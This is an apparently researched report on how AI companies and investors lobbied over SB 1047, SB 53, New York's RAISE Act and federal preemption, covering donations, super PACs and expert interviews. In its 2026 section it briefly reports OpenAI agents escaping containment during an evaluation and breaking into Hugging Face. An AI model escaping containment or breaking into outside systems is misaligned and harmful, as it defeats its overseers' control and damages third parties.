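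This was qualified support for a law that would have bound Anthropic itself. But the letter also noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety policies like those in the bill, while some other developers had none, so complying would have cost those developers more. Anthropic objected most to the parts that let officials intervene before an accident, which were also the parts most likely to delay a release. It argued that the science was too young for fixed rules.

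OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that AI rules with implications for national security should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). In its letter, OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported: one backed a federal institute for AI safety, one gave researchers access to computing, and one funded education. None would have required OpenAI to test a model before releasing it. If OpenAI had simply preferred federal duties to state ones, it would probably have named a federal bill that imposed some.

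Google opposed Wiener's bill unless he amended it, and told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta let anyone download its Llama models, so it had little control over what people did with them and more to fear from liability than a company that kept its models on its own servers. Meta's objection suited its business, but some academics with no stake in Llama shared it.

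Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would probably have covered his own company, xAI. He was also suing OpenAI at the time and may have liked the idea of regulating it. But he had been calling for AI regulation for years before he founded xAI and gained a financial interest in the outcome, which makes it more likely that his support was sincere.

Investors fought the bill hardest. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that it would hurt start-ups. The computing used to train models was growing about fourfold a year, the firm noted, so a company using a hundredth of the bill's computing threshold would reach it in a little over three years. The bill's $100 million cost threshold would still have protected most small companies, but the firm replied that some start-ups had raised more than that. It also worried that the bill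 would harm anyone who modified a large model. Wiener largely addressed this concern two weeks later by exempting modifications that cost less than $10 million, but the firm still opposed the bill.

Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage startups, organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) traces this claim to a clause in the bill that would have made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing, but not to make an honest mistake.

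Both investors said they were defending small companies against large ones, but both also owned stakes in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The article adds that every major AI company, including Anthropic, was either lobbying against the bill itself or belonged to a trade group that was. Anthropic therefore paid dues to an organisation opposing a bill that Anthropic later judged worth having, though membership doesn't prove it agreed with the opposition.

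### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

The companies opposed the bill and the governor vetoed it, but that doesn't show that their opposition caused the veto. Researchers can test a causal claim within a single case by *process tracing*. They work out what evidence each rival explanation should have left, then look for it.

Some traces are necessary: an explanation fails without them, but finding them proves little. For example, OpenAI's letter could have persuaded Newsom only if he received it before he decided. Other traces are close to conclusive, such as a private memo in which Newsom told his staff that he was vetoing the bill because companies had threatened to leave. Governors rarely publish such memos, so not finding one means little. Most traces fall between these two kinds, and they help only if they are more likely under one explanation than under its rivals.

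Three explanations for the veto are company pressure, Newsom's own views and expert advice.

In May 2024, Newsom told an AI conference that California could put itself in a "perilous position" by overregulating, though he also thought the state had an obligation to lead. OpenAI did not send its letter until August, so it can't have created his doubts about regulation. However, Wiener's office had been talking to people in the industry since the previous autumn, and those people could have contacted the governor too.

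Newsom's own views are also hard to separate from the industry's. Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) describes him explaining his approach on stage with Marc Benioff, who heads the software company Salesforce and is godfather to Newsom's eldest child. Such friendships may reduce the industry's need to lobby him.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, only partly adopted the companies' case. He rejected a claim close to OpenAI's main argument, that California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security. He also objected that the bill ignored smaller models, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had complained that it would cover too many companies. He was closer to the industry in wanting rules that depended on how people used a model. Near the start, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI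 companies. This looks like what Hacker and Pierson call structural power, since a governor with so many companies to lose has reason to worry about their leaving even if none threatens to.

Newsom's veto message is weak evidence by itself, because a politician who had given in to pressure would also try to give respectable reasons. It is more useful when compared with SB 53, which he later signed. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 covers only the largest models, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His complaint that the vetoed bill left out smaller models therefore can't have been decisive. SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's audits, large penalties and ban on dangerous releases, which would have cost companies the most.

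Expert advice does not explain the veto well, because the experts disagreed and Newsom had to decide which ones to believe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two highly respected AI researchers, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, opposed it. When Newsom announced the veto, he also announced that Li would help lead a review of AI risks, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Li had also founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Newsom may still have sincerely trusted her judgement.

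Companies could also have influenced the governor through other politicians. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz warned that Apple and Meta were already withholding AI products from Europe because of its rules. Five days later Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made the same argument about Meta in a letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats. OpenAI then quoted Lofgren's letter in its own. She could easily have read about Meta's decision in the news, so the overlap only suggests that companies influenced her. But opposition from Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi made it easier for a Democratic governor to veto a bill that the state Assembly had passed by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

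The political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED that officials who could not predict the bill's effects may have heard many people in the industry call it dangerous and decided that a veto was safer. His account fits the evidence better than any of the three explanations alone. Newsom already worried about overregulation, and the companies gave him reasons for worry, which he had no good way to check. If they had stayed silent, he would probably have been more likely to sign, but the public record can't show how much more likely.

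### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The experts had more influence on the second bill. In June 2025, Li and the other leaders of Newsom's review published their final report, which recommended more transparency, safety incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment of models. Wiener's new bill had mostly covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, but in July he expanded it to include published safety plans and incident reports.

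The July version also required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement in September, shortly before the final votes. The experts had favoured outside assessment and the industry disliked compulsory audits, so on this point the final law was closer to what the industry wanted. This is the clearest sign of company pressure in the sequence, but it isn't conclusive, because the experts had not asked for that exact requirement and Wiener may have been trying to satisfy Newsom.

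OpenAI (2025) had less success when it asked Newsom in August to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had done both, so it would have met the new duties without doing anything more. The final law lets companies follow a federal standard instead, but only for incident reports and only if the standard is at least as strict.

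Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. A year earlier, it had told Newsom that transparency alone could let companies publish very weak safety plans and face little more than public disapproval, so it also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 penalises companies that break their own plans but does little about weak plans. Anthropic may have decided that this was the most California would pass, or it may have been happy with a law that required little beyond what the company already did.

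Trade groups representing Google and Meta opposed SB 53, and Andreessen Horowitz still objected to states regulating how developers build models. Meta and OpenAI praised the bill after Newsom signed it. Praise at that point is weak evidence of what they had wanted, and they may just have been relieved that it wasn't SB 1047.

### New York and federal preemption

New York went through a similar sequence more quickly. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to SB 53. New York's deadline for reporting a safety incident is stricter than California's, at 72 hours.

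Many AI companies and investors wanted federal *preemption*, in which Congress would override state AI laws and stop states from passing more. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Dario Amodei had called the ban "too blunt". In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

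The companies mainly argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow them down without making anyone safer. This could become a serious problem, but the California and New York laws are so alike that complying with the second takes a developer little extra work. A company that wants one national standard should be willing to accept state laws until Congress has passed it. The House proposal would have blocked state laws for a decade without replacing them.

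Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The accusation fits SB 53 badly, because the law does little to keep anyone out of the market. Most of its duties fall on companies large enough to afford them easily, including Anthropic, and small competitors are largely exempt. Anthropic could still benefit from a reputation for caution or from stricter laws later.

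### The government acts in 2026

In April 2026 Altman published a blueprint of what he called "people-first policy ideas" for how the government should reduce AI's risks and deal with its effects on the economy. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, collected reactions to this kind of advice. Jeff Hauser, who runs a group that monitors corporate influence on government, thought AI companies should be regulated but should not write the regulations. Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied that officials know so little about AI that rules written without the industry might not work. Both points seem right, and lawmakers could address both by requiring companies to share what they know without letting them draft the rules.

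In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Altman spent that week in Washington. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that he wanted more money and scientists for testing at the Commerce Department, but no requirement that companies get approval before releasing a model. The government could then discover that a model was dangerous but would have no special power to stop its release. His position matched what he had told Cruz a year earlier but differed sharply from the licence he had proposed in 2023.

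The government had more power than the order suggested. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and argues that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

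Anthropic had spent years asking for rules different from those it faced in 2026. In its 2024 letter, it wanted companies to write their own safety plans and feared that officials would intervene too readily before any harm had occurred. Two years later, officials took its best products off the market, though no AI law specified when they could do so. Anthropic would earn about $1.7 billion in 19 days at its rate for the first half of 2026, but it presumably lost much less than that because customers could still use its older models.

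The withdrawal is evidence that Anthropic had not captured its regulator. It also shows that a company that asks for regulation risks helping to persuade officials that its product is dangerous and then having no say in what they do about it. A founder who cared only about profit might learn from this to keep quiet, or to ask for a clear law that limits what officials can do.

In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's executives then called more often for federal safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Critics doubted their sincerity, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund a group that campaigns against restrictive rules.

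The break-in could have changed the executives' minds. It also gave them a reason to repair their reputation and made a strict law more likely, so a founder like the hypothetical head of Cedar would have called for mild rules at the same time. A change in what they asked for would be more informative than a change in how often they asked. One test is whether OpenAI supports binding rules for models it has not yet released. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so a law that applied only when a company released a model would have applied too late.

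By September, Altman sounded more comfortable with government review. He told Axios that officials had examined OpenAI's new model, Astra (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." After what had happened to Anthropic in June, a company might reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused. The White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell what it requires or whether it applies equally to competitors.

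### Which positions followed the money

OpenAI's position changed most clearly with its commercial interests. It proposed licences when it had few products that licensing could delay, and opposed prior approval once delays had become expensive. Altman explained the change by saying he had learned more about the world. That may be true, since competition from China had become a stronger reason to avoid delay. But the change also saved the company money, so it is hard to tell how much he was influenced by what he had learned.

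Anthropic's position changed less, although it had far more to lose in 2026 than in 2024. It still wanted safety rules and opposed federal preemption, even after the White House had attacked it for this. But it has mostly asked for things it was already doing, so its requests have not tested its convictions very hard. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew what worked. If it still thinks in late 2027 that the science is too young for such rules, that will start to look like an excuse.

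Meta's objections to SB 1047 fit closely with its decision to give away its models. Musk's support for the bill is the hardest to explain by financial interest, because the bill would probably have applied to his own company and he had held similar views before he owned that company.

| Company | Stated mission | Main revenue | Public position | Documented request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Subscriptions and sales of access to its models | Wants federal rules that do not slow it down | 2023: consider licences. 2024: reject SB 1047. 2025: accept federal agreements in place of state rules. 2026: fund testing without requiring approval |
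| Anthropic | Develop advanced AI for humanity's benefit | Sales of access to its models, mainly to businesses | Wants safety rules and opposes broad preemption | 2024: amend SB 1047, then qualified support. 2025: pass SB 53 |
| Google | Organise the world's information and make it useful | Advertising | Supports regulation in general but warns against state rules that deter development | 2024: amend SB 1047 |
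| Meta | Build the future of human connection | Advertising | Wants rules that leave room for open models | 2024: remove duties from SB 1047 that open-source developers could not meet |
| xAI | Understand the universe | Subscriptions, advertising and renting out computing power | Musk has long called for AI regulation | 2024: Musk publicly urged California to pass SB 1047 |

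## Donation and lobbying records

US law requires companies and donors to report much of what they spend on lobbying and election campaigns. Because these cost money, while a letter to a governor costs almost nothing to send, the reports help to show how hard a company tried to influence the government, though often not what it wanted.

### What the records cover

Companies that employ lobbyists must file quarterly reports on their federal lobbying that list the amount spent, the bills and subjects discussed, and the parts of government contacted. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed export controls and a bill that would make data-centre developers pay for the electricity their centres need, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). But companies don't have to say whether they support or oppose a bill, so two companies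 that spent the same amount lobbying on opposite sides could file reports that look identical.

The federal totals leave out state lobbying, so they miss most of the lobbying over California's SB 1047. They also leave out most advertising, and staff who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying. Trade groups report their own lobbying without saying how much of it each member paid for.

Election law bars companies from giving money to candidates for federal office. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang (2017) explain in *Do CEOs Affect Employees’ Political Choices?* that individuals can give up to a limit, and that candidates must name anyone who gives them more than $200. Since 2010, companies and individuals have been able to give unlimited sums to *super PACs*, committees that campaign for or against candidates but may not give them money.

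Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. If a founder gives $10 million to such a nonprofit and it passes the money to a super PAC, the public record shows only the nonprofit's name. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls this "dark money" and recommends that Congress require more disclosure.

*The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) also lists charitable gifts, political connections and the mobilisation of employees as ways companies influence politics. Lobbying and election reports cover little of this, so they show only the minimum a company could have spent on political influence.

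### How researchers infer an executive's politics

Few chief executives answer surveys about their politics, but many donate to candidates under their own names. *The Politics of CEOs* (Cohen, Hazan and colleagues, 2019) examines the donations of more than 3,800 people who ran large listed US companies between 2000 and 2017. It classifies chief executives as Republican or Democratic if at least two-thirds of the money they donated went to that party. By this rule, 57% were Republican and 19% Democratic.

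Unsal (2017), in *Political Contributions and Firm Performance*, used a continuous score instead:

score = (donations to Republicans − donations to Democrats) / total donations.

Unsal scores executives' political donations on a scale from −1 to 1. An executive who gives $6,000 to Republicans and $2,000 to Democrats scores 0.5. Anyone who donates nothing scores 0, so an executive with strong views and no recorded donations gets the same score as one who gives equally to both parties. This is a serious weakness, because Unsal found donations for only 2,037 of the 4,585 chief executives in the sample.

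A more precise method is to track which candidates received the money. *The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022* (Steel, 2025) used scores that place donors and politicians on the same left-right scale based on who gives to whom. A donor to a progressive Democrat such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez therefore scores further left than a donor to a conservative one such as Joe Manchin.

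Steel applied these scores to 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 US companies. The average moved from 0.29 in 2001, modestly conservative, to −0.05 in 2022, close to the centre. About 86% of the shift came from turnover, and individuals' scores hardly changed. Chief executives were more conservative than other executives, but most of this difference existed before their promotion. This suggests that executives' general political outlook is fairly stable, as a predisposition should be.

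Donations can still mislead. An executive who wants access to both parties may give to both and look more moderate than they are. A single left-right scale also fits technology founders poorly, since most of them wanted redistribution without tight regulation in the 2017 survey. A founder who gives only to Democrats because of health care would look liberal on this scale, even while fighting every new rule on technology.

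### Whether the leader changes the lobbying

Several large studies have found that companies with different kinds of leaders lobby differently. Bruce Rudy and Andrew Johnson followed 100 large companies over 27 years. *Study examines CEO influence on corporate political activity* (Carver, 2016) reports that younger and newer chief executives, and those with degrees in business or law, were more likely to build in-house lobbying teams. Older and longer-serving ones were more likely to hire outside lobbyists. Rudy thinks outside lobbyists are especially good at preserving existing policy, which such executives tend to prefer. The study is about age and training, though, so it provides little evidence about ideology.

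Unsal's study of 2,503 companies between 2000 and 2012 found that those with Republican-leaning chief executives lobbied on more bills and spent more on lobbying. Their lobbying also seemed to bring worse returns, since it was followed by a lower market value relative to the company's assets. Some executives may have used shareholders' money to pursue their own political goals, or companies may lobby more when they are already in trouble.

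Scott Kuban and his co-authors studied more than 4,100 listed companies between 1998 and 2018, according to Tulane University's *Research shows CEO political ideology alignment influences lobbying strategy* (2022). They found that companies tended to spend less on lobbying and rely more on outside lobbying firms when their chief executive's ideology was further from that of the governing party. Kuban attributes this to these executives having fewer useful contacts in government. The effect was weaker in heavily regulated industries, where companies keep up relationships with both parties.

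Unsal's result has another possible explanation. Republicans held the White House for eight of the study's thirteen years and the House of Representatives for most of them. Republican-leaning executives may have lobbied more because their party held power, rather than because Republicans are more inclined to lobby.

None of these comparisons shows that the leader caused the difference. Boards may choose a chief executive who suits a political strategy they already have. For instance, an oil company that has decided to fight a climate bill might hire a conservative with friends in Congress. Its lobbying would rise after the appointment, but it might have risen just as much under anyone else. Unsal acknowledges that companies may select managers to fit their goals.

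One way to reduce this problem is to study companies whose chief executive leaves for reasons unrelated to politics. Babenko and colleagues did this for large listed companies between 1999 and 2014. Employees gave about three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. When a new chief executive supported different candidates, employees' donations tended to shift toward those candidates, even if the previous chief executive had retired or died.

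A CEO's death is useful to researchers because the board didn't plan it. But the board still picks the successor, and it may use that choice to change the company's politics. Donations didn't shift before the departures, which is some evidence against this. The study measures employees' donations, not lobbying, and employees may copy their boss's donations just to please the boss.

Steel also examined which companies signed a public statement against state laws that its organisers considered hostile to LGBTQ people. Companies with more conservative leaders were much less likely to sign. To check whether this was only because liberal executives choose liberal companies, Steel predicted each company's ideology from the average at other companies in its industry, and the relationship remained. However, companies in the same industry may copy each other's statements, which would exaggerate the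 effect. Signing a statement is also a much smaller commitment than opposing a rule that affects profits, and Steel notes that lobbying on economic issues may be a harder case.

Investors can also influence a company's politics. Bertrand and co-authors found that companies changed which candidates their political committees supported after large investors bought stakes in them. This happened even when an investor bought the shares only because the company had joined a stock index. A change in a company's donations might therefore reflect its new owners' politics rather than its chief executive's.

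### Founders and hired chief executives

The selection problem is different for founders, because no board hired them to carry out an existing strategy. But few studies separate founders from other chief executives. *Political behavior in family- and founder-controlled firms* (Clark Muntean, 2016) comes closest, comparing the campaign contributions of 251 companies in 14 industries. Companies controlled by founders or their families gave in a more partisan and ideological way than others in the same industry, even when outside investors could buy their shares.

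One would expect this if control lets founders act on their beliefs. A hired chief executive who offends half of Congress may have to answer to the board, while a founder with most of the shareholder votes can usually ignore complaints. Still, the study combines founders with heirs, who may not share the founder's mission, and it covers contributions but not lobbying. Founders who seek control may also have been more partisan from the start.

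No large study appears to isolate a founder's effect on lobbying. A good one would compare how lobbying changed at companies whose founders died or fell seriously ill with how it changed at similar companies whose founders stayed. Founders of large companies rarely leave this suddenly, so researchers would need decades of data, and most of the companies would be very unlike OpenAI.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

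Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. Nvidia spent $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 total. Only Meta and Nvidia have a founder as chief executive, and they spent the most and the least of the five, so these figures don't suggest that founders lobby more than hired chief executives.

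The totals also cover every subject a company lobbies on, including taxes and children's online safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google leading the spending.

OpenAI and Anthropic spend less on lobbying than Meta, but their spending has grown quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.1 million and OpenAI spent $1.5 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter.

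Anthropic's increase runs against the pattern Kuban found, since the company was in open conflict with the Trump administration. It may have needed lobbyists because of that conflict. It was also becoming part of a more heavily regulated industry, and Kuban found that the governing party's politics matter less in such industries.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. UA.News's figures for the individual companies, including $2.2 million for Nvidia, show the same rise but add up to only $5.8 million. POGO may have added reports from outside lobbying firms, which could count some money twice because companies are supposed to include those firms' fees in their own totals.

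Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was about $17 billion, and it spent roughly 0.012% of that on federal lobbying. Lobbying totals are weak evidence of how much a company cares about a rule, because almost any rule worth fighting over would affect its income by far more than the lobbying costs.

Some of this money goes towards aims other than stopping or shaping safety rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, thinks companies have lobbied as much for government support as against regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). OpenAI has also lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information. Companies might want this protection so that they can warn each other about dangerous flaws, or so that they can compete less.

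### Who paid for the AI super PACs

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It supports candidates of both parties who want a single national standard for AI in place of state laws. The group started in August 2025 and raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

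The best-known founder among its donors is Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave $25 million with his wife Anna. They had pledged another $25 million, but according to a September 2026 New York Times report cited by Reuters, they backed out. The reason is not public, but the report came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, count a total of $50 million from the Brockmans and describe it as mainly for Republicans. That description fits the gift to MAGA Inc. better than the one to Leading the Future. But the MAGA Inc. gift is weaker evidence of what the Brockmans want from AI regulation, because Trump decides on far more than AI.

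Public First Action, a nonprofit with linked super PACs, opposes federal laws that would override state AI rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million in early 2026 and had given at least $40 million by October, about seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards.

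| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | MAGA Inc. | $25 million |
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz | Personal and company | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | At least $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | A super PAC that supports AI safeguards | $1 million |
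| Meta | Company | Its own committees for state elections | About $65 million planned |
| Elon Musk | Personal | Mostly Republican super PACs | About $474 million |

Meta set up its own political committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California. They focus on state elections, which makes sense for a company that wants to avoid more bills like SB 1047.

OpenAI says the Brockmans' donation to Leading the Future was personal. The distinction matters legally and to other shareholders, who did not pay for the donation. It probably matters less to a member of Congress, who knows Brockman is OpenAI's president and may not care which account the money came from. The distinction also lets a company call for regulation while one of its founders funds opposition to it.

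Leading the Future says it wants a national law, so those two positions aren't necessarily contradictory. A fairer test is how the group treats politicians who write rules like those OpenAI says it can accept. Leading the Future promised to spend millions against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act. The final act resembles the California law that OpenAI praised, but Bores's original bill was stricter, and the group could have opposed him for that reason.

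Anthropic's gift looks better under the costly-support test than its lobbying does, because openly opposing the president's policy on state laws risked retaliation. But $40 million is only about five hours of the company's revenue. Stan (2026) adds in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that Anthropic restricted its contribution to policy education. Such a restriction may have little effect, because a group that receives money for education can spend more of its other money on elections.

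Amodei's $1 million was small relative to his wealth. He owned shares worth close to $18 billion, so it was equivalent to someone with $100,000 spending about $6.

Musk gave far more than any other technology founder. El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026) says its total is probably too low, because federal records then ran only to 14 October and some of his money went to groups that don't name donors. Most of his money went to general Republican campaigns, and his companies depend on the government for space contracts and much else. His donations are therefore weak evidence of what he wants from AI regulation, even though he had supported SB 1047 two years earlier.

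### What happened in the races

The AI groups did well in the primaries. Bores lost his primary. In Texas, Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on four Republicans, who all won or reached a runoff. Public First also had successes, most notably defending Representative Valerie Foushee against a challenger from the left.

The industry did worse in the November elections, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Most of the candidates that Leading the Future supported in close races lost, although it had saved most of its money for candidates who were expected to win, according to a WIRED report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

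| Candidate | Race | What AI groups did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat | House, New York | Leading the Future opposed him | Lost the primary |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat | House, North Carolina | Public First spent over $1.6 million for her | Won the primary |
| Melissa Bean, Democrat | House, Illinois | Leading the Future spent over $1 million for her | Won the primary |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | House, Florida | Leading the Future spent over $300,000 for him in the primaries | Won in November |
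| Laurie Buckhout, Republican | House, North Carolina | Leading the Future supported her | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Aaron Flint, Republican | House, Montana | Leading the Future supported him; Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent over $1 million against him | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Darline Graham, Republican | Senate, South Carolina | A super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for her | Lost in November |

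Miller and colleagues present the result as a rejection of politicians who sided with the AI industry. Some evidence supports this view. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, and several Democrats won after campaigning against data centres. Manny Rutinel, who made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign, won a House seat in Colorado.

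But Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in races where AI was hardly an issue. The exit poll doesn't show how many votes AI changed, because someone who always votes Democratic could also call AI a major factor. And the AI groups had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections, so the November results were a limited test of the effect of their spending.

### Why wins and losses do not measure influence

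Buckhout was a success for Leading the Future in March but a failure by November, which shows that a group's record can depend greatly on when it is measured.

The record also depends on which candidates the group chooses. Suppose a super PAC supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 43 of the 50 to win, or 86%, even if its money has no effect on the results. Groups have a good reason to support likely winners, because a grateful member of Congress can do more for them than a candidate who lost.

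A poor record can also hide a real effect. If a national swing towards the other party left those ten candidates with a 10% chance each, and the group's advertising raised that to 20%, eight of them would still lose on average. Journalists would call the campaign a failure even though it had doubled the candidates' chances. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without it, which is difficult when both sides choose their races carefully.

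Leading the Future spent millions against Bores and he lost, but that doesn't show that the attacks caused his defeat either. He faced several other candidates in the primary and might have lost anyway. The attacks could even have helped him a little by making him famous as the industry's enemy.

The larger effect may be on politicians the group never attacks. Suppose a state senator values keeping her seat at 100 points and sponsoring an AI safety bill at 2. If she thinks the bill would provoke a campaign that raises her chance of defeat by 3 percentage points, her expected loss is 3 points, which is more than the bill is worth to her. She drops it, and the super PAC has spent nothing on her race. If 50 legislators make the same calculation after watching Bores lose, one expensive primary could stop dozens of bills.

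Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into not risking their careers on AI safety. Haworth opposes Leading the Future, but its public promise to spend millions against Bores fits her account, since a group that wanted only to defeat him could have kept its plans quiet until the advertisements started.

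The cryptocurrency industry's campaign against Sherrod Brown is the clearest example of how political spending might influence a candidate even if he wins. The industry spent heavily to defeat Brown, a frequent critic, and he lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024. He ran again in 2026 and won, despite more than $64 million in spending against him. But during the campaign he softened his position and said that crypto had a role in the economy, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). The industry's spending may have prompted this change, but Brown may also have been trying to win over Ohio voters who owned cryptocurrency, and he still promised to take on what he called the "crypto/data center crowd".

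Threats also become less effective if enough of the targeted candidates win. After November, a legislator who wants to regulate AI can point to Rutinel's victory as well as Bores's defeat. Researchers could look for changes in the threat's effect by counting the AI safety bills legislators introduced before Leading the Future started, after it attacked Bores, and after the November elections. They would need to compare legislators in competitive primaries with those in safe seats, since a threat to fund a challenger should worry the first group much more. If sponsorship fell mainly among vulnerable legislators, that would be better evidence of influence than Leading the Future's record of wins and losses.

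## Interviews and coded documents on industry influence over AI policy

Donation records don't show when a legislator drops a bill because she fears a super PAC, or when a founder wins over a senator at dinner. Researchers have studied this kind of influence by interviewing people who work on AI policy and by *coding* documents, which means reading them and sorting their contents into categories.

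### What policy experts described

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviewees worked for European organisations. The researchers found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and did not approach anyone working at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI.

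The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, and two others settled the disagreements. The researchers describe the coders' agreement as very high but give no figure.

| Channel | Interviews | What companies do | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | Telling officials that regulation would cost the United States an AI race with China |
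| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials directly | Private dinners with lawmakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence research through money, jobs and computing power | At a conference on AI ethics, many in a small group of critics of corporate influence had once been affiliated with DeepMind |
| Information management | 9 | Choose what to disclose | OpenAI published much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
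| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for fame or expertise | Politicians like being close to a famous chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for or influence coverage | Sponsored articles, and events held jointly with news outlets |

When a company publishes its own safety policy, even an honest one, it also gives officials a ready-made model for a law. One interviewee thought such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, where an outsider expects to lose.

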